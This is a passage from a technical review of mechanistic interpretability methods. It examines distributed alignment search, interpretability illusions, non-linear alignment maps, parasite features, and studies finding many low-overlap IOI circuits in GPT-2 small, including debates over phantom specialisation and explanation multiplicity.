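Earlier tests assumed that each variable has its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues show how this can fail, using a tiny network that computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 or 1:

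h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

answer = true if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

The network is correct on all four inputs, but neither neuron alone stores p. Take a base input with p = 0 and q = 1, and a source input where both are 1. Swapping p in the algorithm changes the answer to true. Swapping h₁ in the network raises it from −0.34 to 0.60, so h₁ + h₂ is 1.54 and the answer is still false. But the combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ always equals p. Swapping this combination changes both neurons, which changes the network's answer to true.

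Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such combinations automatically. It rotates the activations into new coordinates, each a weighted mixture of neurons. Training adjusts the rotation so that swapping the chosen coordinates produces the algorithm's answers as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. In standard DAS, the researcher chooses the number of coordinates, but *Boundless DAS*, introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it.

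In the first layer of a network trained on the equality task, DAS found coordinates for the two comparisons with an IIA of 100%. The best match using separate groups of neurons scored 73%. By the third layer, DAS scored about 50%. Geiger and colleagues checked whether the coordinates for "w equals x" simply recorded which object w was. This scored 51%, so the network seemed to store the comparison itself.

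The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found coordinates that matched a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", with an IIA of 100%. But those coordinates split almost perfectly into two parts, each recording the identity of one word, so the perfect IIA did not show which variable the model stored.

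### A pathway that opens only under intervention

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a search over directions can connect a variable to the output even when the network itself does not.

Suppose a layer's activations are two numbers, (a, b), and the network's output is b. On every input, a is either 1 or −1 and b is 0. The value of a therefore carries information that the network never uses. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like a causally disconnected, and one like b dormant, because changing b would change the output but b never varies. Now patch from a source with activations (−1, 0) into a base with activations (1, 0):

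| Direction of the patch | Patched activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| a alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| b alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

For the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, the source's coordinate is −1/√2 and the base's is 1/√2. The patch moves the base along the diagonal by the difference, −√2, which adds (−1, −1) and gives (0, −1). The difference in a has changed b, which changes the output. A search for a direction where a controls the output would choose one of the diagonals, even though a has no effect when the network runs normally.

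The last two rows can also be described another way. The two diagonals could be separate paths that both carry a and cancel exactly, much as the negative name movers partly cancel the name movers. The output is b under either description, so we cannot tell which is right just by watching the network run.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. For the position signal that the S-inhibition heads send in the IOI task, they used DAS to find one direction in the MLP block of layer 8, which the known circuit does not use, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then patched between sentences with the opening names in opposite orders. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed, where more than 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name:

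| Patch | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP's 3,072 neurons write into only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected, meaning they cannot affect anything later. Removing the disconnected part from the MLP direction eliminated most of the patch's effect, and patching the entire MLP slightly helped the model. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. No direction there is disconnected from every later component, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if the three name movers cannot read it.

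They found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is the best evidence against the idea that the MLP contains two useful paths that cancel, because an MLP with random weights has learned nothing about names. They also expect such directions to exist in every unused MLP between two communicating components, and they think strong signals are unlikely to cancel almost exactly in all of them.

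The effect may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing found little. In GPT2-XL, Makelov and colleagues showed that ROME's edits to layers 20 to 35 behave much like a change along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the change had almost no effect on the answer. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact. This is not a defect, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but its success is poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

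### Whether this is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that an algorithm with a high IIA is a useful stand-in for the network because it predicts how the network responds to interventions. On this view, a direction that changes the output as predicted reflects the network's geometry, whichever dimensions it has components in.

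They also showed that the test for illusions can reject a correct answer. Makelov and colleagues had built a network with activations (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃, and agreed that the third unit carries the signal. Patching that unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 correctly gives an output of 5. But lowering h₂ by 1 while raising h₃ by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so h₃ lies partly along a disconnected direction. Removing that part reduces the patched output to 1.8, so the test classes the correct unit as an illusion.

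This objection weakens the test but does not account for the random MLP. The two sides also want different things from an explanation. The diagonal in the two-number example correctly predicts a patch's effect but would mislead someone asking why the network gave its normal output.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. Swapping along the MLP direction flipped the answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that a circuit often has several components sending the same signal, so three components that each removed half the logit difference would together flip the answer reliably. Wu and colleagues add that each factual-recall direction was trained on one pair of facts, so it may only insert the other fact's answer.

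Their own search for the name-position signal shows how widely a variable can be spread. In layer 8, DAS scored 0% on every attention head taken alone. S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10 together scored less than 20%. The combined output of the layer's heads reached about 48%, and the residual stream after the layer about 70%. IIA counts only flipped answers, so a head that moves the model partway towards the other name scores zero. These results therefore fit a signal that several heads build up jointly, and no single head in GPT-2 small stores it.

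### Any algorithm in any network

DAS uses rotations, which assume that a variable lies along straight directions in the activations. The definition of causal abstraction has no such requirement. It needs only an alignment map, a reversible function that turns activations into a new set of coordinates and back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof covers swaps between values that real inputs produce, and makes five assumptions:

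- The possible inputs form a list, even if an infinite one, as strings of text do.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
- For every possible answer, each layer has some activation that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The rough reason is that if a layer's activations identify the input, they also determine the value of every variable in every algorithm, and a flexible enough map can extract any of them. If each answer has some activation that produces it, the map can also send every swapped combination to an activation that gives the answer the algorithm requires. The map itself is then computing the algorithm, so a perfect score is little evidence about the network.

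Sutter and colleagues tested how far this holds in practice by using small reversible neural networks as maps. On the equality task, DAS, which uses rotations, had scored lower in deeper layers, so a researcher using it would conclude that the comparisons are easy to find only early in the network. The non-linear maps scored nearly 100% in all three layers, so that conclusion depends on the choice of map. The most complex map scored over 80% even on a network with random, untrained weights.

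They then tried to match a simple algorithm for IOI sentences to language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm records the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. They also matched it to trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task, though less accurately than before training. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. Scores for linear maps roughly followed the model's improvement.

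The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, which these untrained models do not, so the experiments go beyond it. Other results fall short of the theorem. An algorithm that stores the first object in the equality task stayed near 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps having too little capacity. The IOI score was also low when they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another. They describe the proof's map as a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem does not guarantee that a map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs.

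Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers can learn little about a network from causal abstraction without an assumption about how networks encode information. Researchers with good reason to expect a linear encoding can use linear maps. Otherwise they have to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so.

### Which maps to allow

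Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation, because the claim becomes trivial if the mapping between the two is loose enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) take up this debate in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* and propose studying the choice of mapping through generalisation and prediction. The low scores on new names suggest how this could work, because a mapping that has memorised its training examples fails on others.

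They also use a binary version of the equality task to show that one system can have several sets of variables. One model stores whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches. Another stores the final answer and whether the first pair matches. Either set can be calculated from the other, so both describe the same states. But changing "the first pair matches" flips the answer in the first model, where the second comparison stays fixed, and leaves it unchanged in the second, which stores the answer separately. Whether two parts are separable therefore depends on which variables a researcher chooses. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

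Searches restricted to linear maps can still produce false discoveries. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained linear maps to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb is singular or plural. English has no such rule, so "The woman next to the counter" should continue with "is", just like "The man next to the counter". In the language model Pythia-1b, copying the mapped value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man still pushed the model strongly towards plural verbs.

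A small example shows why the type of map matters. Let g be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let the verb be plural whenever n is positive. All the subjects are singular, so n starts at −1. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so swapping g can raise n by at most 1, to 0, which is not enough to make the verb plural. A general linear map can read g along one direction and write along another, so it can raise n to 1 and make the verb plural. The paper proves that such a map exists whenever one direction cleanly separates the inputs, another controls the output, and the groups of inputs are far enough apart. In Pythia-1b, rotations had some effect, but a weaker one than general linear maps.

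The gender rule is an implausible explanation, but the same problem arises with plausible variables. If a model adding 27 and 64 stores the carried 1 separately, replacing it with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but adding a linear map of just two coordinates gave swaps with the predicted effect.

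Three further tests suggested that the model does not use what the map found. First, the researchers set the two coordinates to values across the whole plane. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. By contrast, for a real rule, subject-verb number agreement, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the right verbs. Second, the researchers could also connect the carry signal to changes other than 10. Third, removing both coordinates lowered accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs.

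Researchers can also check whether a swap produces activations the network would never reach by itself, like b = −1 in the two-number example. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that DAS and two other common methods push activations away from their natural range, even when the model's behaviour changes as predicted. But this check can miss the kind of false variable found in Llama, because the direction that changes the output may also be active on ordinary inputs.

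The removal test also has a weakness, since later components may compensate for the removal of a variable that the model uses. And even if the carry found in Llama is an artefact, the model may still store a real carry in a form that linear maps cannot recover.

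## Twenty circuits for one task in GPT-2

A trained search for a variable can find one that the network never uses. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used a trained search to look for circuits instead. For indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, they found twenty circuits that each choose the right name almost every time and have only 11 edges in common. (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, who studied AND and OR gates, are a different team.)

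Chen and colleagues present this as evidence against what they call the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, the idea that each ability of a language model comes from one privileged mechanism, or something close to it. They argue that the usual tests of circuit-finding methods rely on this idea. Some tests score a method by how closely its circuit matches a known correct one. Others give better scores to smaller circuits that still do the task, on the assumption that ever smaller circuits would converge on one essential core.

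### Circuits that must work alone

The circuits in this study are sheaves. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term for a set of edges and weights that still performs a task when everything else in the model is set to zero. Chen and colleagues select only edges and leave the weights unchanged.

Most circuit tests are more lenient because they give edges outside the circuit average or resampled values instead of zero. Yu and colleagues object that these replacements keep too much of the original signal. On IOI, the average cosine similarity between an edge's normal value and its replacement was 0.943 for averages and 0.996 for resampled values. When they set everything outside ACDC's IOI circuit to zero, the circuit's accuracy was 51.6%, about the same as guessing.

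Critics of zero ablation reply that it pushes a network into states it never normally reaches. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) reject this objection in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, an earlier version of the paper, again because patched values may retain traces of the input. But high similarity between a replacement and the original value is weak evidence that the replacement carries information about the task. The neurons Yavuz studied barely changed between questions, so any two of their values look alike.

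The search method, DiscoGP, learns which edges to keep, much as Edge Pruning does. Training has three aims:

- The sheaf alone should give the same answers as the full model.
- The rest of the network, without the sheaf, should do no better than guessing.
- The sheaf should have as few edges as possible.

Chen and colleagues add a penalty for reusing edges from earlier sheaves. If pₑ is the current probability of keeping edge e, R is the set of edges already used and |E| is the number of edges in the graph, the penalty is

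λₒ · (sum of pₑ over the edges in R) / |E|.

The constant λₒ sets the strength of the reuse penalty. The search already penalises every edge slightly to keep sheaves small, and the reuse penalty adds to this for edges that have been used before. The search can still reuse an edge if it helps enough to outweigh the added penalty.

### Two sheaves, then twenty

With this penalty, Chen and colleagues found two sheaves that both solve IOI perfectly:

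| | Sheaf A | Sheaf B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 (3.56% of the graph) | 1,289 (3.97%) |
| Accuracy of the sheaf alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the sheaf | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. Two searches run without a penalty, differing only in their random starting values, found circuits that overlapped by 18.5%.

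The nodes overlap much more than the edges do. Sheaf A uses 68% of the graph's nodes and sheaf B uses 73%. The overlap between these sets is 64%, compared with about 54% if the nodes were chosen independently. The two sheaves therefore differ mainly in how they connect the nodes. Most of the edges they share are in the early layers.

The researchers repeated the search on several kinds of grammatical agreement, as in "Margaret is describing herself", and on the Python documentation task. For each task they found a pair of sheaves with accuracies between 91% and 100% and an overlap between 5.1% and 11.0%.

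They then ran the IOI search twenty times with the penalty and twenty times without it:

| | Average edges per sheaf | Average accuracy | Edges in all twenty | Edges in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different starting values only | 987 | 99.95% | 20 | 6,560 |
| With the overlap penalty | 929 | 99.59% | 11 | 7,382 |

With the penalty, the sheaves for the other tasks shared between 9 and 37 edges. The pattern also appeared in Pythia-160M, where twenty IOI sheaves shared 39 of 11,470 edges, but those sheaves were only about 80% accurate.

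Chen and colleagues conclude that more searches do not lead to a common core. However, adding a sheaf can never increase the number of edges common to all or decrease the number used by at least one, so a small ratio of the first to the second is expected. Comparison with chance is more informative. Twenty random sets of this size would cover about 14,300 edges and almost certainly have none in common. The real sheaves cover about half as many, and 11 edges appear in all of them despite the penalty. The common set fell to 11 edges at the sixteenth sheaf and did not shrink with the last four.

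Those 11 edges are also enough for most of the task, since accuracy is above 90% when everything else is set to zero. An appendix to the paper describes the edges common to all the sheaves as "highly robust or essentially indispensable components" and raises the possibility that the extra edges are partly noise. On this reading, the twenty sheaves look more like one small core with different additions than like twenty mechanisms.

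### Whether the sheaves are spares

Backup heads contribute little until other heads are removed. Chen and colleagues say their sheaves differ because all of them are active while the model runs normally. But their main test cannot show this, since it sets about 97% of the edges to zero.

The model's accuracy without sheaf A is also evidence that B is not an independent alternative. Removing A leaves 31,333 edges, including 1,193 of B's 1,289, but the model then chooses the right name 46.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. If B could support the task inside the full network, the model should still work. The two sheaves therefore do not behave like the two inputs of an OR gate.

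Chen and colleagues treat the low score as a sign that A is complete and do not discuss what it implies for B. B may depend on the 96 edges it shares with A. It may also work only when the rest of the network is turned off, because faithfulness is not monotonic, meaning that extra edges can break a working circuit. The search contributes to the low score as well, since it chooses each sheaf partly so that the rest of the model will fail.

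### Other search methods

Chen and colleagues also tested whether standard methods return stable circuits for IOI. They ran ACDC several times with the same threshold, changing only the order of the attention heads within each layer. With resampled values, the circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every run, and 608 edges appeared in at least one run. With zeros, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, with 302 in every run and 6,951 in at least one.

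This would be expected if GPT-2 contains OR gates, because ACDC discards whichever duplicate it tests first. The circuits found with zero ablation may be larger partly because they need extra edges to supply the constant signals that resampling leaves in place.

For edge attribution patching (EAP), the researchers changed only the names in the prompts. The more edges they allowed, the less the resulting circuits overlapped. Larger random sets overlap more, so this drop suggests that different names produce the same strongest edges but different weaker ones. This is weaker evidence for rival mechanisms, because noisy estimates would also change the weaker edges. The EAP circuits also did poorly on IOI. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that such methods rank each edge separately, so the edges they keep may not form a connected circuit.

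The result for Edge Pruning depended on what the circuit had to reproduce:

| Training target | Smallest overlap between two IOI circuits | Average edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full model's probabilities for every token | 0.340 | 499 | 96.95% |
| The task alone | 0.064 | 320 | 98.65% |

For Python documentation, the smallest overlap fell from 0.344 to 0.109. Chen and colleagues suggest that matching every token's probability forces the search to keep edges unrelated to the task. They think this makes the method look more stable than it is. Yu and colleagues had similarly argued in 2024 that this target unfairly penalises a circuit for losing unrelated abilities.

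But the task score only checks whether "Mary" is more probable than "John", so a circuit can pass while giving both names almost no probability. Chughtai and colleagues had criticised the IOI logit difference for the same reason. More circuits can pass such a narrow test, so some of the variety comes from the scoring. The scoring does not explain all of it, because an overlap of 0.34 is still far from a single circuit.

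### The argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis. It holds that a task in a large language model has many faithful circuits with little overlap, because a network contains so many possible circuits. The argument runs as follows:

1. Treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to the model's output on a given prompt, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects.
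2. Round these sums. If there are more circuits than rounded values, at least two circuits must have almost the same effect.
3. If the number of circuits is large enough, two of those with almost the same effect must also have few edges in common.
4. If the model prefers its answer by a wide enough margin, a small change in the output does not change the answer.

Suppose there are 20 edges, each adding between −1 and 1 to a logit. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of them, and each sum lies between −5 and 5. Rounded to the nearest 0.01, the sums can take 1,001 values, so some choices must have the same rounded sum.

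Two circuits with the same sum agree with each other, but both may be wrong. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that each circuit's output stays close to the full model's. It then proves that if two sets of edges have little overlap and matching effects, both circuits give the same answers as the model. The theorem assumes that such a pair exists, so it does not show that GPT-2 contains one.

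The proof includes a condition under which a matching pair must exist, but Chen and colleagues do not check whether GPT-2 small meets it. A rough calculation suggests that it does not for a normal test set. The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. The two circuits must match on every prompt. Even if each prompt had only ten possible results, 46 prompts would give 10⁴⁶ combinations, more than the number of circuits. Matching pairs could still exist, because results on similar prompts are related, but counting alone does not guarantee them.

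The additive model is also a strong simplification. It leaves out normalisation and assumes that edge effects add up even when a search removes almost all the edges, but many of the interactions measured in GPT-2 small are far from zero. The experiments therefore support the hypothesis more strongly than the theorem does.

### Three edges

Chen and colleagues searched the 11 common edges exhaustively for the smallest set that still performs the task. They found a circuit of three edges in a row:

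- e₁ runs from the input to the first MLP block (MLP 0).
- e₂ runs from MLP 0 to the value input of head 10.7.
- e₃ runs from head 10.7 to the output.

With everything else set to zero, this circuit outputs the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing the three edges from the twenty sheaves lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. A new search that could not use any of the three edges found no sheaf with an accuracy above 80%.

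The core therefore looks essential, but Chen and colleagues argue that none of its edges is. They removed the edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| e₁ | 99.9% |
| e₂ | 99.9% |
| e₃ | 99.8% |
| e₁ and e₂ | 31.3% |
| e₁ and e₃ | 31.4% |
| e₂ and e₃ | 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The paper's text describes these as removals within the three-edge circuit, which cannot be right because removing any of that circuit's edges would break its only path from the input to the output.

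Removing a second edge from a chain should add little damage, yet each pair here has a positive interaction of about 68 percentage points, as spares do. Once e₃ is gone, e₂ can affect the output only through the few components after head 10.7. It is unclear why removing e₂ as well should do so much damage, especially since Erramilli found that removing both negative name movers, including 10.7, improves the logit difference. Chen and colleagues do not explain the collapse, so these figures need replication.

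An accuracy of 31% is also worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The damaged model ranks the wrong name above the correct one on 69% of prompts, so it still has information that distinguishes the two names but uses it to favor the wrong one.

To show that the model can do without all three core edges, Chen and colleagues divided the IOI prompts by the order of the names. The right answer comes first in ABBA prompts, as in the example with Mary and John, and second in BABA prompts. They searched each group separately and found sheaves they describe as highly functional, which use none of the three edges and less than 3.5% of the graph. They conclude that the core seems indispensable only when IOI is treated as one task.

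Dividing the prompts also makes the task easier. The correct name always comes first in ABBA prompts and second in BABA prompts. A circuit could therefore solve either group from position alone, without detecting that a name is repeated, and would then fail on the other group. These sheaves show that the model has other ways to solve two simpler problems, which is weaker evidence about IOI itself.

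### A possible shortcut through head 10.7

Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally lowers the logit of the name it attends to, so its central position in a circuit that gives the right answer is surprising.

Chen and colleagues do not discuss how the circuit works, but its edges suggest an explanation. The circuit keeps only the head's value input. The query and key inputs, which determine where the head attends, are zero at every token, so the head should attend equally to every token in the prompt. It would then suppress each word in proportion to how often that word occurs.

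In the example, "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once. If each occurrence lowers a name's logit by 0.5, the circuit lowers "John" by 1.0 and "Mary" by 0.5, which favors "Mary". The rule works in either name order, and the head only has to suppress the name that occurs more often. The circuit's errors could come from the head suppressing some names more strongly than others.

In the intact model, the same head attends to the name the model is already predicting, usually "Mary", so it works against the right answer. If this explanation is correct, zeroing the query and key inputs reverses the head's effect on the task. The circuit would then be another pathway that is active only under intervention, like the ones Makelov and colleagues found. It would show what GPT-2's weights can do, but not how the model normally solves IOI.

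This explanation could be tested with the sentences Wang and colleagues used to confuse the model. Adding "Mary had a good day" makes both names occur twice, but the full model still preferred the right name 77% of the time. A circuit that only counts names should do so about 50% of the time. The same test would be useful for the twenty sheaves, which all contain these three edges but also have hundreds of others, some of which may affect where head 10.7 attends.

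## When two circuits differ, do they compute different things?

Chen and colleagues' twenty circuits for IOI share few edges, but they may still compute the answer in the same way. Finding out requires comparing what the circuits do. Two studies from 2026 made this kind of comparison and reached opposite conclusions. Bayat Makou and colleagues found many different circuits that seem to carry out the same computation. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale found circuits for a single task that make unrelated errors and support contradictory descriptions of the model.

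### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a task built from unrelated words. The model reads five random words, then a sixth, then ten others, then the first five again, and has to predict the sixth. They sorted words by frequency in The Pile and drew prompts from four frequency bands. A fifth condition mixed the bands in natural proportions. The same rule solves the task in every condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

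These circuits seemed to specialise in rare or common words. In all five models, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger than circuits for common words. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits for common words scored 72% on rarer ones.

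To test for specialisation, the researchers started with the edges that ACDC had found in all five conditions and added the remaining edges from one condition's circuit. If the added edges were specialised for that condition, such as rare words, they should help most there. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own condition and by 73 points on the others. The researchers call the second gain divided by the first "transfer efficiency". It was 97% in this model and between 81% and 96% in the other models.

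Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as those found in only one condition. But in every model the gain equals the gap between the common edges and the full circuit, so they probably added every edge outside the common set. If so, the result means that whole circuits work almost as well on other words as on their own.

The common edges alone did not reproduce the full circuit's accuracy, reaching only 14% of it in the largest model. Adding edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges found in only one condition closed almost none of it, and only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three runs.

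Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialisation. The circuits differ as if they had adapted to different inputs, but the differences have no matching effect on what the circuits do. The researchers attribute this to ACDC having to select between routes that work about equally well, so that small differences in the prompts change which routes it selects. When they ranked edges by a separate measure of importance, most of the edges found in one condition fell beyond the cutoff for a circuit of that size.

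They also swapped activations between bands in the full model, at the last token of the prompt. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. But the swaps worked best late in the network, for instance at layer 23 of 24, when the model may have almost finished computing the answer. A swap there could succeed however the model had found the answer, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

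Each circuit kept a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on its own condition. This advantage was not significant under zero or mean ablation, but zero ablation left the larger models' circuits with almost no accuracy, so there was little to compare. A second task, subject-verb agreement, gave similar results, with a transfer efficiency of 94% to 99% across three bands. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger in that task.

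### Could the test detect a real difference?

A test that finds no specialisation is informative only if it can find specialisation that exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt tells the model which rule to follow:

- Find the earlier occurrence of a given token in the prompt and answer with the token that followed it.
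- Ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the answer in a table memorised during training.

Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads in the last three layers damaged only the copying rule, while removing the MLPs in those layers damaged only the memorised rule. This confirmed, without relying on a circuit search, that the two rules used different parts of the network.

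The researchers ran the same search and tests on these six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The test can therefore distinguish a mechanism that depends on attention from one that depends on MLPs. It might miss a subtler difference, and Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that it would detect competing mechanisms in an ordinary pretrained model.

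### Keeping edges or keeping whole components

The results also depend on how researchers test a circuit. If a circuit includes one of a head's 50 outgoing edges, edge-level evaluation lets only that edge carry the head's normal output, and the other 49 carry corrupted values. In source-level evaluation, all 50 carry the normal output, because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

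Source-level evaluation can make a circuit look far more complete than it is. For the edges common to all five conditions, it raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest Pythia model and by 85 points in the largest, from about 12% to about 97%. Most of the accuracy in the largest model comes from connections the search did not select, but a researcher using source-level evaluation would attribute it to the common edges.

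Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend using edge-level scores as the main measure, running each search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. They also recommend testing each circuit on the other conditions before claiming that two circuits are different mechanisms.

### Scores that depend on the settings

The evaluation level is one of many choices that affect a score. Miller and colleagues compared seven published circuit studies and found that no two had used the same combination of settings. When they varied the settings for the IOI circuit, its faithfulness rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the replacement averages and was consistently higher for prompts in which the right name comes second.

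A circuit's score even depends on whether you average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit, with some individual prompts scoring tens of thousands of percent.

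The kind of ablation can also change the task. With zero ablation, an IOI circuit must work out that the next word should be a name, while mean ablation supplies this information. Two circuits found with different kinds of ablation may therefore differ because they perform different tasks.

### One task under 15,840 combinations of settings

Mahale measured how much such choices matter when they all vary together, using the IOI task in GPT-2 small and only settings from published implementations. The combinations covered seven ways of scoring edges, seven kinds of ablation, four kinds of corrupted prompt, four evaluation metrics, three size thresholds, two sets of prompts and five random samples. One of the scoring methods crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. Only 7,561 of these produced a circuit; in the rest, no circuit met the threshold.

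The motivation is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including the system's general logic. The Act does not require circuits, but Mahale considers mechanistic interpretability an obvious source of evidence for this documentation. A filing based on a circuit is of little use if a second analyst using the same tool would file an incompatible one.

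Mahale therefore wrote a fixed program that turns each circuit into a short statement. The statement says whether the circuit lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed in size. The flip rate is the probability that two combinations of settings give different statements. If N combinations produced a circuit and n of them gave a particular statement, then

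flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1),

where the sum runs over all the different statements.

The flip rate was 73%. The most common statement, produced by 41% of combinations, placed a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common, produced by 28%, placed a sparse circuit in the late layers. Mahale proposes that a provider should file a statement only if it is the most common one and reaches a required share of the combinations. The early-layer statement would fail even at the most lenient threshold considered, 80%.

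Holding the evaluation metric constant reduced the flip rate to 59%, and doing the same for any other single setting reduced it by no more than about three percentage points. Circuit size mattered much more. The median overlap between two circuits was only 4%, but the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Based on Mahale's reported counts, 18% of all pairs consist of a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge one, which can overlap by at most 0.1%.

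When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the statement, the flip rate fell to 27%. Random circuits of the same sizes flipped 38% of the time, so the search results do carry information about where the behaviour lies. But these averages hide large differences between sizes. The table gives flip rates for the full statement at five of the ten sizes:

| Edges in the circuit | Number of combinations | Circuits found by search | Random circuits |
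|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The advantage over random circuits comes entirely from the smaller sizes. A random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches all 156 heads and MLPs, so it always leads to the same statement. The stability of the 10,000-edge circuits is equally uninformative, since they contain almost a third of the graph. Between 10 and 2,000 edges, where the statement could be informative, the circuits found by the search flipped on 34% to 58% of pairs.

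### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale argues that phantom specialisation cannot explain these results, because interchangeable circuits should get the same prompts right and wrong. To test this, Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two circuits each answer 90% of prompts correctly and their errors are unrelated, they still agree on 82% of prompts, and kappa is 0. If they fail on the same prompts, kappa is 1. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got wrong gave almost no information about another's errors.

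But a low kappa is weak evidence of different mechanisms. The circuits' average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on their size, and a circuit with 51% accuracy is barely better than guessing between two names. Two such circuits would make unrelated errors because neither performs the task. More accurate circuits could share a mechanism but be missing different supporting edges, and so fail on different prompts.

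The copying circuits may have a low kappa too. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. Those circuits had average accuracies between 88% and 96%, and two circuits in that range with unrelated errors would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts. This rough calculation from averages suggests that the disagreement between the studies may be less about the data than about what "the same function" means. Bayat Makou and colleagues mean that a circuit still works on other inputs, while Mahale means that two circuits succeed and fail together.

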